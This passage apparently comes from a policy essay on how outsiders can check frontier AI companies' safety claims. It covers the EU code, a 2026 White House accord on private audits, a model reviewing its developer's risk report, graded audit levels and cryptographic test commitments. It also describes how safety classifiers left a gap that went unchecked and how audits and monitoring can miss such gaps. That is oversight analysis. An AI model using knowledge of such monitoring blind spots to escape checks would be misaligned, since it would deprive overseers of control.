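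The public gets far less, because the code's signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may also leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The conditions that would overturn a company's argument are usually safe to publish, so it is a pity the code doesn't require companies to publish them.

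### The White House accord

The American federal government has asked for private audits instead of publication. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company is to have: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

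*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies later agreed. The companies have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The board committees should "aim" to meet by the same date. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

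Little is known about what the auditors will see. The accord gives them the useful task of checking whether a control works, which a convincing company report doesn't establish. An auditor who took that task seriously could have found Anthropic's gap by sending a test message from a contractor's account. An auditor who accepted the company's own list of controls and where they applied would have tested the classifiers only where they were running, and missed the gap. The terms of each contract determine which kind of audit takes place, and the public may never learn which it was because the auditor reports to the board.

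The government's own reviews are also confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, a coalition asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. The framework supports an executive order of 2 June. The request is modest, because officials can publish what they test for and still keep a model's test results secret. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell what a government review of a model means.

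### Checking in confidence

When a named organisation reviews an argument under a confidentiality agreement, as METR has done for Anthropic, the public learns who did the review and usually something about the terms. Readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgement and trust that the developer disclosed the relevant evidence, since a reviewer can't vouch for a system it wasn't told about. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, had not asked for one when the August report came out, according to The Next Web.

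For that report, Anthropic also had an instance of its model Mythos 5 review the draft. The model could search internal messages, documents and code, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, criticised Anthropic for cutting an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without the incident.

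An AI reviewer can read far more than a human team and needn't retain confidential information afterwards. But Anthropic had trained this one, and it was assessing an argument about models like itself. The reviewer acknowledged this conflict of interest at the start of its review. The result would be more credible if an outside organisation had chosen the model, written its instructions and confirmed what it could search. The published criticism makes Anthropic look worse, which is at least some evidence that the exercise wasn't a formality.

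In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic arrangement, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

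Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might interview staff and examine the model's internal workings and training, as well as the company's use of computing power and its governance records. Some material would be available only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises. Boards and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically if any of them changed.

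Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. An audit at the first level could easily have missed the classifier gap for this reason. An audit of the whole organisation would have had a better chance of finding it, provided the auditors asked about contractors.

They also argue that transparency alone can't give the public well-founded trust, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. That is true of training data and dangerous test results, but less so of pass marks, questionnaires and lists of who can use a model, which companies could publish now. Many of the paper's 45 or so authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would benefit from a market in audits. This doesn't make them wrong, but readers should be wary if a company offers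 an audit in place of details it could safely publish.

In a graded audit, the auditors report how closely they looked, but the public still has to trust that the reported level is justified and that the auditors weren't lenient with a client who pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could revoke accreditation.

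Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. Before a test, a developer could write down its questions, scoring method and pass mark, put the file through a hash function and publish the short string of characters it produces. Any change to the file would give a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. A reviewer who later sees the file can confirm that the developer didn't move the pass mark after seeing the score. The file should also contain a long random number. Otherwise, if the file held only a whole-number pass mark from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

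Publishing a string for one test doesn't stop a developer from preparing many tests and revealing only the most flattering. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, and the developer runs 20 independent tests, the model has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The developer therefore has to publish a string for every test it plans and account for all of them afterwards.

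A published string shows what the developer planned, but not that it ran the test. Some processors can provide evidence of that by running a program in a sealed area and signing a statement of which program ran, on what data and with what result. A developer could run a secret test on a secret model this way and publish the signed score with the hashes of both. The public would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody had broken the chip's protection. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs. It doesn't rely on the chip, but it takes far more computing power than the test itself.

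Even a perfect proof of this kind doesn't show that the questions were good or that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. It also doesn't show that customers use the same model that was tested, unless the company's servers sign similar statements about what they are running. During the eleven months when the contractors' conversations went unchecked, Anthropic could have produced a valid proof that its classifiers scored highly.
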